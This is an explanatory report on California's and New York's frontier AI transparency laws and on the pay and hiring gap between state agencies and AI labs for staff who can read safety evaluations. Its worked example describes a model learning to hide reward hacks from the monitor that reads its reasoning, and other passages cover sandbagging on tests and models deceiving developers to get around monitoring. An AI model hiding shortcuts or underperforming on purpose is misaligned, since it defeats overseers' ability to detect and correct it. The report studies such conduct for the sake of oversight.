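# Technical staffing and pay gaps between US state agencies and frontier AI labs

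## What state law asks officials to read, and what skill that takes

A frontier developer is a company that has trained an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold set in both California and New York law. Both states place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known frontier developers. Their models are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision.

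Developers judge how dangerous a model is mainly through model evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. Testers may ask the model for help with a biological weapon and have experts grade the answers, let it attack a practice computer network, or look for signs that it deceives its users. In a published document called a safety framework, the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including which test results would count as a warning, what safeguards would follow, and how it decides whether to release a model.

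Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws work by having companies disclose documents that officials can then read. The laws' effect depends on whether the states employ people who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, and frontier developers want to hire the same people.

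### What developers must publish or send

The table below lists the duties. The California entries draw on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The New York entries draw on DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's guide to the act as finally amended.

| Document | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
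|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | On the developer's website; yearly review; material changes online within 30 days, with reasons | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | On the developer's website, before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Same |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
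| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | To the same new office, within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having grounds for a reasonable belief in it |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | To an appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers | No such duty | To the same new office, before operating in the state; renewal every two years |

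The framework and the transparency report contain most of the technical material. The law names no recipient for them, and a developer complies by publishing them on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Much of the transparency report is plain product information, such as release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. In California, Gluck notes, a developer may include all this in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model.

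The quarterly summaries go directly to the state. They concern models that a company uses internally, which may include models the public has never seen. New York's office must set up a secure channel so that developers can submit the summaries in confidence.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three involve harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by the theft of model weights, and an official can recognize them without special training. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer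 to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. To identify this kind, an official has to judge whether the model deceived anyone or made an error, and whether the setting counts as a test. In New York the report may arrive three days after the developer first had reason to suspect an incident, when the developer itself may not know the answers.

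California divides the work. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the Department of Technology may recommend changes to the legal definitions. New York gives most of the work to one office inside a financial regulator. That office can write rules, and the large developers pay its running costs. Penalties in New York reach $3 million for repeat violations. DWT points to the regulator's long record in cybersecurity regulation, and also warns that both acts could be prime targets for federal agencies, which President Trump has ordered to challenge burdensome state AI laws.

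### Four levels of work

Reading a safety document can mean very different jobs, and the skill it takes depends on which of them the state has in mind.

A formal check confirms that a required document exists, is complete and arrived on time. An administrative officer with a calendar and a checklist can do most of it, but knowing that something was due is harder. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but the developer's own framework sets the criteria for "substantially modified", and an unreported incident leaves no visible gap in the files. New York's office has to carry out formal checks because its tasks include monitoring compliance and publishing a list of the large developers that have filed. California's law requires less of officials. The Office of Emergency Services must run a reporting channel and write a yearly anonymized report on incidents, which in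 practice requires reading the submissions, but the law has no comparable requirement for the frameworks on company websites.

Legal review means judging whether a document meets the wording of the statute. It needs lawyers who know the act and understand enough technical vocabulary to apply its definitions. They would ask whether an event fits the definition of an incident, or whether a trade-secret justification covers the passage a developer blacked out. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it, so the lawyers would also compare what a developer did with what it promised. California's Attorney General may bring such a case but has no duty to look for one. In New York, monitoring compliance implies at least some legal review.

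The developer writes the promises, though, and can keep them narrow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a "frontier compliance framework" weaker than its own safety policy, with nothing binding on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary flexibility. If a developer offers such a document as its statutory framework, a lawyer can enforce only what is in it, even if the company has promised more elsewhere.

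Technical reading means judging whether the tests that the developer describes support its safety claim. A model that scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge may lack the knowledge, but the testers may also have made too little effort to draw it out, or the model may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the company's newest flagship model, has separate passages on "elicitation", meaning the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and on deliberate underperformance. Someone who has built or run model evaluations will know to look for those passages and what they should contain. Judging claims about pathogens or network intrusion also requires a biologist or a security specialist.

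Both states allow their officials to do this technical reading, but neither requires it. Neither law prescribes particular tests, as Gluck observes, so officials have no statutory standard for judging a developer's work. Yet both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is one of the laws' central prohibitions, and it is nearly unenforceable without technical reading, because a statement about test results can be literally accurate and still mislead, and an official who cannot interpret the test has no way to notice.

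Independent testing means running one's own evaluations on the model. It takes engineers, computing power, secure facilities and, for serious work, more access than an ordinary customer gets, such as a version of the model without its safeguards. Neither act requires the state to test models or developers to provide access for testing. Developers only have to describe how they use third-party evaluators. New York's department may adopt rules "as needed", which might let it require more, though the extent of that power is untested. California's SB 813 relies on private assessors instead. The limited scope is deliberate. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that they aimed to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on the developers' own care.

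Even a well-staffed office would find the science unsettled. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on the benchmark. A state that hires a technical reader is therefore paying for judgment that it cannot write down as a procedure for a generalist to follow.

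### A worked example: Google's 61 percent

A passage on reward hacking, after page 92 of Google's October 2026 report, shows what the judgment involves. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program so that it passes. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text, often with the help of another model, to catch shortcuts that the final answer does not reveal.

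Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

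A reader who sees only the first figure will mistake it for good news unless they know that the 61% measures how often the model wrote about shortcuts, not how often it took them. They must also know that training changes whatever the grader can see. If the grader penalizes a model for writing "I will hard-code the answer", the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or just by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it is usually easier. A fall in open discussion could therefore mean that the model has become more honest or more secretive, and only a measure taken from somewhere other than the reasoning text can show which.

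Google had such a measure. Features of the finished solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the same run. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 were silent and 89 were openly mentioned. If actual hacks rose at the same rate as those features, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 silent and 80 openly mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in vocabulary is far bigger than that, so the model was probably also using fewer or vaguer words for the hacks it still mentioned.

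Models change in many ways during training, so mentions of hacking might have declined even without the penalty. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the training process, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good but limited evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A careful reader would still want to know whether a small experimental run is any guide to a full-scale one, and how Google detected hacks that the model did not mention, because the 36.4% is only as reliable as the detector.

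Google printed the figures side by side and drew the unfavorable conclusion itself, so no official had to spot the problem. But the statutes call for summaries from large developers, and a summary might include only one of the figures. If it reported only that discussion of shortcuts had fallen by 61%, it would pass a formal check, and a lawyer would find it accurate.

### What expert readers concluded about Anthropic

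Few people outside the companies do this kind of technical reading as a job. Some work at METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports are a fair stand-in for the assessments the states will receive in summary, because much of their argument concerns models used inside the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment that remain. A security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company's rating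 of this risk had moved from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Any official could spot that change by comparing the two reports, but judging whether "low" is the right rating is much harder.

In October, three METR researchers assessed the same risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that it was low, but their reasons differed from Anthropic's. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. For a regulator, the reasons matter more than the rating, because if the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet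 do great harm, the risk has to be reassessed for each stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally skilled readers with only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favorably. The reviewers also describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no access beyond the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

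An earlier review shows in more detail what skill this takes. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also found a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it partly because METR's own evaluations had shown that the model was not capable of such work.

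Some of the skills used in that review are scarcer than others. A patient official with the raw answers could have found the miscount, and a state could borrow a survey methodologist from a public university. Seeing the gap in the logic takes familiarity with how AI research is done. The evidence that convinced METR came largely from independent testing, which neither state has provided for in these acts. An official who read the same pages just as carefully, but had no test results, would have found the argument inadequate and could not have known that its conclusion was sound.

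More access does not always produce a firmer answer. In November, METR took a much deeper look that included extensive non-public data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low as of July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the underlying evidence allowed several readings and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

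State officials' access to developers' documents will be closer to the public's than to METR's. Both acts let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator may be able to demand that text later, but neither act requires developers to send it to the state routinely. The confidential quarterly summaries could include some of what the public versions omit, but the statutes largely let developers decide how much detail to give, and an official would have to know what was missing to ask for it.

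## Pay scales and job adverts: how large the gap is

The people best suited to technical reading are those who build and run model evaluations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include salary ranges when they advertise for them. California and New York publish the pay ranges for their own staff, so much of the gap can be calculated. The midpoint salary for a Google DeepMind post that asks for five years' experience is 1.9 times what New York would pay a newcomer in a senior professional grade. With shares included, the ratio could approach 3. For some OpenAI and Anthropic posts, it is close to 4 on salary alone.

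### State pay ranges

A state agency must place each new post in a job classification, a civil service category that fixes the duties, minimum qualifications and pay range. An AI evaluation post could plausibly fit several existing classifications, and would have to go into one of them unless the state created a new one.

The California figures below come from the *Civil Service Pay Scale* (2026) of CalHR, the state's human resources department, updated in August. CalHR lists monthly pay, so the table shows monthly pay multiplied by twelve. The New York figures are the yearly rates that took effect in spring 2026 under the state's civil service law, listed in the New York State Senate's *Salary grades; minimum and maximum salaries* (2026).

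| State | Classification or grade | Start of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Research Data Specialist III | $100,704 | $126,060 |
| California | Information Technology Specialist III | $114,084 | $152,880 |
| California | Research Scientist Principal | $126,360 | $163,596 |
| California | Attorney III | $130,224 | $183,900 |
| California | Attorney V | $151,908 | $202,596 |
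| California | Executive assignment (C.E.A.) | $124,188 | $256,440 |
| New York | Professional grade 23 | $90,582 | $114,585 |
| New York | Professional grade 27 | $111,708 | $137,590 |
| New York | Professional grade 31 | $137,163 | $166,974 |
| New York | Professional grade 37 | $186,525 | $222,485 |
| New York | Managerial grade M-4 | $133,245 | $168,152 |
| New York | Managerial grade M-7 | $180,562 | $223,625 |

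None of the California titles fits well. A May 2026 advert, the State Water Resources Control Board's *Information Technology Specialist III* (2026), sought an enterprise infrastructure architect, a very different job from judging whether a test of a model's bioweapons knowledge was hard enough. The research scientist series includes titles in epidemiology, chemistry and microbiology, so it might suit a team's biologist better than its machine learning engineer.

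California also pays its lawyers more than its technical specialists. The minimum salary for an Attorney III is 14% higher than for an IT Specialist III, and the maximum is 20% higher.

The bottom of the range matters more than the top for an outsider because, under the Water Board's advert, people new to state service start at the minimum. A notice from the California Water Boards cites the state regulation that allows appointment at the entrance rate, and names two classifications that the boards hire above the minimum, attorneys and water resource control engineers. Unless the state made a similar exception for evaluation staff, an engineer who left a lab after ten years would start as an IT Specialist III on $114,084, the same as someone who barely met the minimum qualifications.

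Actual pay for some posts is slightly lower than the advertised range. A State of California advert for a Research Data Specialist III discloses a temporary 3% cut in base pay through June 2027, in exchange for five hours of leave credit a month. The advertised range doesn't include the cut, so a specialist at the bottom of it would receive about $97,700 a year instead of $100,704. Five hours is about 3% of a full-time month, so pay per hour worked barely changes, but an applicant comparing two offers will notice the smaller paycheck.

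The same pay scale also contains much higher salaries. CalHR lists an investment director at CalPERS, the pension fund for state employees, at $240,750 to $401,250, and the fund's chief investment officer at $450,000 to $750,000. The fund's chief actuary can earn up to $368,750, while the chief actuary of the Department of Insurance, which regulates insurers, can earn up to $208,152. California can evidently set pay ranges that compete with private employers, and it has done so for its pension fund, but it offers much less to a regulator hiring from the same profession.

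New York assigns its professional staff to numbered grades, each with a hiring rate for newcomers and a job rate at the top. Grade 23 is the one most clearly tied to technical work. New York State Civil Service's *Information Technology Specialist 3 (NY HELPS), Box* advertised an Education Department post at that grade and listed the old pay range of $86,681 to $109,650. The current range is 4.5% higher.

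Staff qualify for a pay advance after each completed year in their grade, according to the *Compensation FAQ* from their union, PEF. In grade 27, six advances of $3,503 and a final one of $4,864 cover the full range of $25,882, so a newcomer needs seven years to reach the top, known as the job rate. The FAQ adds that members with a qualifying degree or license also receive a yearly supplement. The law also sets general raises of 4% in 2027, 3.5% in 2028 and 3% in both 2029 and 2030.

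New York could in principle have a well-paid technical post without changing its pay grades. The highest managerial grade, M-8, starts at $152,241 and has no maximum in the schedule. The schedule also does not apply to exempt appointments, which the state fills outside the competitive civil service process.

### What frontier developers advertise

The closest match to a mid-career evaluation researcher's job is Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026). The role involves measuring and ranking risks from frontier models, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and requires five years' experience with deep learning or large models. A second post, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Framework Risk Modelling and Governance*, is closer to policy. Its title suggests that the holder will work on the Frontier Safety Framework, which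 state officials are supposed to read.

OpenAI pays more. Its advert *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is for someone to train AI agents to act safely and to build evaluations that reveal new risks. Applicants need no background in safety, only strong research or engineering skills. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) is for the same safety department. In mid-2026 OpenAI was also looking for a research engineer to work on frontier evaluations, and another advert was for a researcher in alignment oversight.

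Anthropic's broadest pay range is for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, who builds and tests autonomous AI systems and develops defenses against them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is for someone who runs machine learning experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models. The last column of the table shows the midpoint of each range divided by $111,708, the hiring rate for New York's grade 27.

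| Employer | Work | Salary range | Midpoint | Multiple of New York grade 27 hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier risk assessment | $174,000–253,000 | $213,500 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety framework and governance | $207,000–300,000 | $253,500 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | Frontier evaluations | $205,000–380,000 | $292,500 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight | $250,000–445,000 | $347,500 | 3.1 |
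| OpenAI | Misalignment research | $295,000–445,000 | $370,000 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety and evaluations | $380,000–500,000 | $440,000 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | Autonomy red team | $320,000–850,000 | $585,000 | 5.2 |

All of these ranges start above the top of the pay scales for California's IT Specialist III and New York's grade 31. A senior state specialist at the top of the scale would still get a raise by accepting the lowest salary at Google DeepMind. State pay overlaps with these ranges only for senior lawyers, executives and the highest New York grades.

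The 5.2 in the last row deserves little weight. Anthropic ties required experience to the job's internal level, so its $320,000 to $850,000 range probably covers several ranks, and a mid-career hire may earn well below the middle. Even at the bottom of the range, the multiple is 2.9.

Leadership posts pay more. The news outlet Kalinga TV reported in *$555,000 salary with equity* that OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who oversees how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The salary is 2.2 times the most that California can pay in an executive assignment, but it is well within the range for the CalPERS chief investment officer.

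These figures leave out shares, and the adverts don't give a dollar value for them. OpenAI offers equity with each of its four posts. Its misalignment advert describes the equity as generous and adds performance bonuses for eligible staff. Anthropic lists optional matching of equity donations among its benefits for the red team post, which implies that employees own equity they can give away. Google DeepMind offers equity and a bonus, with a target bonus of 15% of salary for the risk assessment post and 20% for the governance post. It warns that share grants are discretionary, need approval from the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or the board's delegate, and create no right to further grants.

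The value of the shares matters because they could be worth as much as the salary or very little. Companies usually hand over shares in installments over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. The price may also have fallen by the time the employee can sell. Any estimate of total pay at a lab therefore depends on an assumed share value, so it is best to make estimates with several values.

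### One evaluation researcher, three comparisons

Suppose an evaluation researcher with a little over five years' experience wants to live in New York City, one of the locations for Google DeepMind's risk assessment post. Suppose also that the state creates a post at grade 27, four grades above the IT Specialist 3. That grade is a guess at what the state might accept for a senior specialist with few or no staff to manage. Finally, assume that the state pays the hiring rate and Google DeepMind pays the middle of its range.

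The midpoint of Google DeepMind's salary range, $213,500, is 1.91 times the New York salary of $111,708, a difference of $101,792 a year. The ratio would be 1.56 at the bottom of Google DeepMind's range and 2.26 at the top. It is about the same in California, at 1.87 for the starting salary of an IT Specialist III. For a state that paid 20% less than New York, the ratio would be 2.39.

**Total compensation** adds the bonus, shares and each employer's retirement contribution to salary. The 15% bonus target comes from the advert. The other figures are assumptions: a state pension worth 15% of salary, a Google retirement contribution of 5%, and shares worth $100,000 a year when granted. The comparison excludes health insurance for both employers.

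- New York: $111,708 + $16,756 pension = $128,464
- Google DeepMind: $213,500 + $32,025 bonus + $10,675 retirement + $100,000 shares = $356,200
- Ratio: 2.77

Shares account for most of the increase over the plain salary ratio. Without them the ratio is 1.99, hardly above the salary comparison, because the bonus and the state pension roughly cancel out. Each additional $50,000 a year in shares raises the ratio by about 0.39. Doubling the pension's assumed value to 30% of salary lowers it only from 2.77 to 2.45.

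**Five-year earnings.** New York's schedule runs to 2030, so the salary of someone hired in spring 2026 is predictable. The table assumes the employee earns one advance each spring.

| Year | Grade 27 hiring rate | Advances earned | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $111,708 | none | $111,708 |
| 2027 | $116,176 | 1 × $3,643 | $119,819 |
| 2028 | $120,242 | 2 × $3,770 | $127,782 |
| 2029 | $123,849 | 3 × $3,883 | $135,498 |
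| 2030 | $127,564 | 4 × $4,000 | $143,564 |
| Total | | | $638,371 |

With a pension worth 15%, the total rises to $734,127. The salary grows by 29% between the first year and the fifth, an attraction of the state job that a comparison of starting salaries does not show.

The Google DeepMind estimate assumes no raise in five years, which favors the state. Salary, bonus and retirement contributions come to 5 × $256,200 = $1,281,000. The shares have a face value of $500,000 but are worth less than that to an employee, because the company might grant fewer than expected, the price might fall, or the employee might leave before receiving them all. Counting them at half adds $250,000, for a total of $1,531,000 and a ratio of 2.09.

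A 50% discount is harsh for Alphabet shares, which anyone can sell on the stock market. It would be more reasonable for a company whose staff can sell shares only at certain times or with permission. With Alphabet shares at full value, the five-year ratio would be 2.43 instead of 2.09. With the discount, it would be 2.19 if Google DeepMind also raised the salary package by 3% a year.

The next table repeats the last two comparisons for other share values.

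| Shares granted per year | First-year total compensation ratio | Five-year ratio, shares at half value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| $50,000 | 2.38 | 1.92 |
| $100,000 | 2.77 | 2.09 |
| $200,000 | 3.55 | 2.43 |

"About twice as much" is therefore a fair description of the gap for this pair under a wide range of assumptions about shares, as long as the employee discounts them and stays for five years. If the lab grants $100,000 a year in shares and the researcher counts them at half their value, choosing the state job costs the researcher nearly $800,000 over five years.

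The grade the state chooses can change the pay ratio as much as the shares do. The same Google DeepMind salary is 2.36 times the state salary at grade 23, 1.56 times at grade 31 and 1.14 times at grade 37. If New York could justify paying a technical reader at the top of its professional scale, it would come close to Google DeepMind on salary without a new law on pay. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, goes further by paying outside the civil service scale. US federal agencies have their own pay limits.

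Closing the salary gap for a team of five would cost New York about $509,000 a year, which is small for a state budget, and the state can pass that cost on to the large developers. It will probably be harder to persuade the state that someone who supervises nobody belongs in a grade that pays as much as a senior manager earns.

Putting state jobs in a higher grade would not be enough to match the highest salary offers. The salary midpoint for OpenAI's agent safety post is 2.4 times the hiring rate even at grade 37. A candidate with that offer would need reasons other than pay to take the state job.

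### Nonprofits, universities and law firms

Many people who could do technical reading will never get an offer from OpenAI, or would turn one down. Their realistic alternatives include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, universities and, for lawyers, private firms. Nonprofits and universities don't offer equity, and law firms don't offer it to junior lawyers, so the comparison is between salaries and retirement benefits.

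Under the same pension assumptions, an employer that contributes 5% toward retirement can match New York's first-year grade 27 package with a salary of about $122,000. METR has to recruit engineers who could also work for the companies it reviews, so it can hardly offer an ordinary charity's salaries. Someone who enjoys the work may value METR's access to unpublished evidence as much as salary.

The state has a better chance of recruiting from universities, at least among people early in their careers. Postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, typically earn well under $122,000, so a permanent state post would offer them more pay and security. Established computer science professors are harder to recruit because they often earn more than that and would have to give up their own research to take a full-time state job.

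Lawyers can also earn more in the private sector. By the same method, a firm would need to offer about $143,000 to match the starting package of a California Attorney III, and large commercial firms pay new law graduates well above that. Still, public agencies have long hired lawyers for less than private firms pay, and a lawyer can see what a career in an attorney general's office looks like, while a machine learning engineer who joins a state agency has few predecessors to ask.

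### The limits of advert data

Advertised pay ranges are much wider at the labs than in government. The top of grade 27 is 23% above the bottom, compared with 166% in Anthropic's red team advert. A candidate's pay within such a range depends on rank, interviews and bargaining, and the company does not publish the result. Using the midpoint is a convention, and it could be wrong by $100,000 or more in either direction. Records of agreed pay would be far better evidence than any advert.

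State figures are more precise, but state adverts can also be wrong. The New York advert for an IT Specialist 3 understated the current salary by 4.5% because it predated the new schedule, and the California advert for a data specialist overstated current pay by 3%. Both errors are small compared with the gap. The starting step is a bigger source of uncertainty. If New York hired the researcher at the top of grade 27 instead of the bottom, the salary ratio would fall from 1.91 to 1.55. The rule on where new hires start can therefore raise pay as much as a four-grade promotion.

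Job security is a benefit that salary ranges don't include. California lists a 12-month probation period for an IT Specialist III, and an employee who passes it can expect far more protection than a lab offers. One way to value that protection is to work out how long the lab job would have to last to match the state package. Excluding shares, the researcher at Google DeepMind would earn the equivalent of New York's five-year package, including the pension, in about two years and ten months. Someone who expected to lose the lab job at that point and find no other work for the next two years would break even. Few engineers with this experience would expect that. A person with young children, a health condition or a visa that depends on the employer might still reasonably prefer the safer job.

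The pension's value depends on an employee's age, length of service and final salary. The 15% used in the calculation suits someone who intends to stay, but an engineer who leaves after two or three years may get little from the pension.

Working hours also affect the comparison. New York advertises a 37.5-hour week with no mandatory overtime, while the labs' adverts give no hours. If the researcher worked 50 hours a week at Google DeepMind, the ratio of hourly salaries would be 1.43, compared with 1.91 for annual salaries. Income tax narrows the gap further because it takes a larger share of the higher salary. The lab job still pays more after these adjustments, but the choice between the two is closer than it looks from the advertised salaries.

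Adverts are even less useful for judging whether the posts are alike. Google DeepMind's researcher designs new ways to measure risk and writes the code for them. Anthropic's engineer builds autonomous systems, some of them connected to robots. A state official who mainly reads developers' summaries needs to be good at critiquing evaluations but needs less engineering skill, so comparing the job with the labs' most technical posts overstates the skills the state has to pay for. The governance post at Google DeepMind may be a fairer comparison, where the salary ratio at grade 27 is 2.3.

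But the salary a state must offer ultimately depends on the candidate's other offer, however different the two jobs are. OpenAI's agent safety post is open to strong engineers with no safety experience, and its advertised salary starts at $380,000. Anyone with the skills for that post can earn that much, whether or not the state job would use those skills. The state can keep its costs down by looking for people who have the judgment to find the flaw in an evaluation but not the engineering record that OpenAI pays for. Job adverts can't show whether higher pay would bring in better officials.

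## Hiring rules and surveys of state technology offices

A state with the money to hire a technical reader would still have to do so through its civil service. California and New York have both loosened their hiring rules in recent years, mainly to fill ordinary vacancies faster. For a machine learning researcher, the civil service exam is now a fairly small obstacle, and the job categories and minimum qualifications are bigger ones.

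### How California fills a technical post

To hire someone, a department first chooses a job classification. The closest ones for AI evaluation are the IT specialist and research scientist series. Changing the classifications can take years. CalHR's *Generalist Class Consolidation* describes a project to merge 67 classifications into eight, which began in 2015 and took effect in January 2026. That project covered more than 30,000 posts, so creating a single classification for a few evaluators should be much quicker, but a department that needs someone this year will probably use an existing one.

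The hiring department cannot hire anyone who lacks the minimum qualifications for a classification. For an IT Specialist II, an exam bulletin from CalHR (2023) requires outside applicants to have five years of information technology experience, including one in a lead or expert role. Private-sector and unpaid work both count. A degree can replace some of the years, but only if it includes 15 semester units of information technology or closely related coursework, according to a screening chart from the California Department of General Services. Another of that department's charts defines "closely related" as the study of computing, with software engineering and geographic information systems among the examples. An applicant with a two-year associate's degree needs three years of experience for the IT Specialist II and, according to the chart for the IT Specialist III, five for the higher post.

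The next step is the exam, which for many posts is a questionnaire. The California Department of Justice's *Application Process* describes the name as somewhat misleading because the exam asks about applicants' professional background. The score puts applicants in a rank on an eligible list. Departments can generally consider only the top three ranks, as the California State Personnel Board's *List Eligibility Information* explains, although one rank can hold many people with the same score.

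The candidate then applies for a particular vacancy. In July 2026 the state announced a new hiring guide that simplifies this stage, and CalHR's *August 2026 Statewide HR Policy Forum* (2026) describes the steps. The hiring manager writes down job-related criteria, reads every application and sorts them into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Personnel staff check minimum qualifications only for the "yes" group. A panel of at least two people interviews the candidates and ranks them. The manager then chooses a candidate, and may pass over the highest-ranked one, checks references and writes a short memo justifying the choice.

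Screening used to take about 23.6 staff hours per recruitment, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California accelerates and modernizes state hiring process* (2026) projects that the guide will cut this by 80–85%. This saves staff time, but candidates may not notice much difference. CalHR's director, Monica Erickson, told the Sacramento news site Abridged that most recruitments should take about 90 days. Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year* (2026) reports that they often take longer because managers write the criteria or assemble the panel after applications have arrived. At that pace, one resignation could leave a round of developers' quarterly summaries without a technical reader.

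Unusual candidates also compete with many other applicants for a manager's attention. CalHR's *California Fast-Tracks Hiring* (2025) reports more than 1.4 million applications by mid-November 2025. The governor's office says the state hires an average of 28,500 people a year, which works out to roughly 50 applications per hire.

Under the rule, newcomers start at the minimum salary, but some classifications have several pay ranges for different levels of experience. The California Department of Education's 2026 advert *Information Technology Specialist I* listed three, and a newcomer who qualified for the highest would start 21% above one who qualified only for the lowest. New employees then serve a probation of six or 12 months, depending on the classification. Those who complete it gain permanent status, according to the California Department of Technology's *State hiring process*.

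### How New York does it

New York's traditional process is slower because candidates must wait for the state to hold an exam for the job title they want. The state then ranks those who pass by score, and an agency ordinarily chooses among the three highest-ranked people who will take the job. The process can take months (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2025). Exam-based hiring can also be slow in New York City, which runs its own exams. It often takes 15 months to get from exam to hire there, according to *Hochul Extends Program to Hire Government Workers Faster. Mamdani Opts Out* (Garber, 2026), though this figure does not measure how long the state takes.

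Since April 2023, state agencies have been able to avoid most of this through NY HELPS, a program that waives exams for the titles it covers. Agencies hired 42,506 people through the program by the end of May 2026, and the state has extended it to June 2028. The appointments are permanent, and SUNY Oswego, a state university campus, tells applicants that they must still meet the minimum qualifications. In January 2026 the Civil Service Commission approved 40 more titles, according to PEF's *NY HELPS* (2026). The grade 23 IT Specialist 3 post from the pay comparison was a NY HELPS vacancy, so an evaluation researcher applying for a similar post would not have to take an exam.

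New York intends to make a similar approach permanent. The New York State Department of Civil Service (2026) told legislators that most candidates will eventually take an online exam on their training and experience, much like California's questionnaire. It had also changed the qualifications for about 800 job titles so that equivalent experience can replace a college degree.

### Where a machine learning researcher would get stuck

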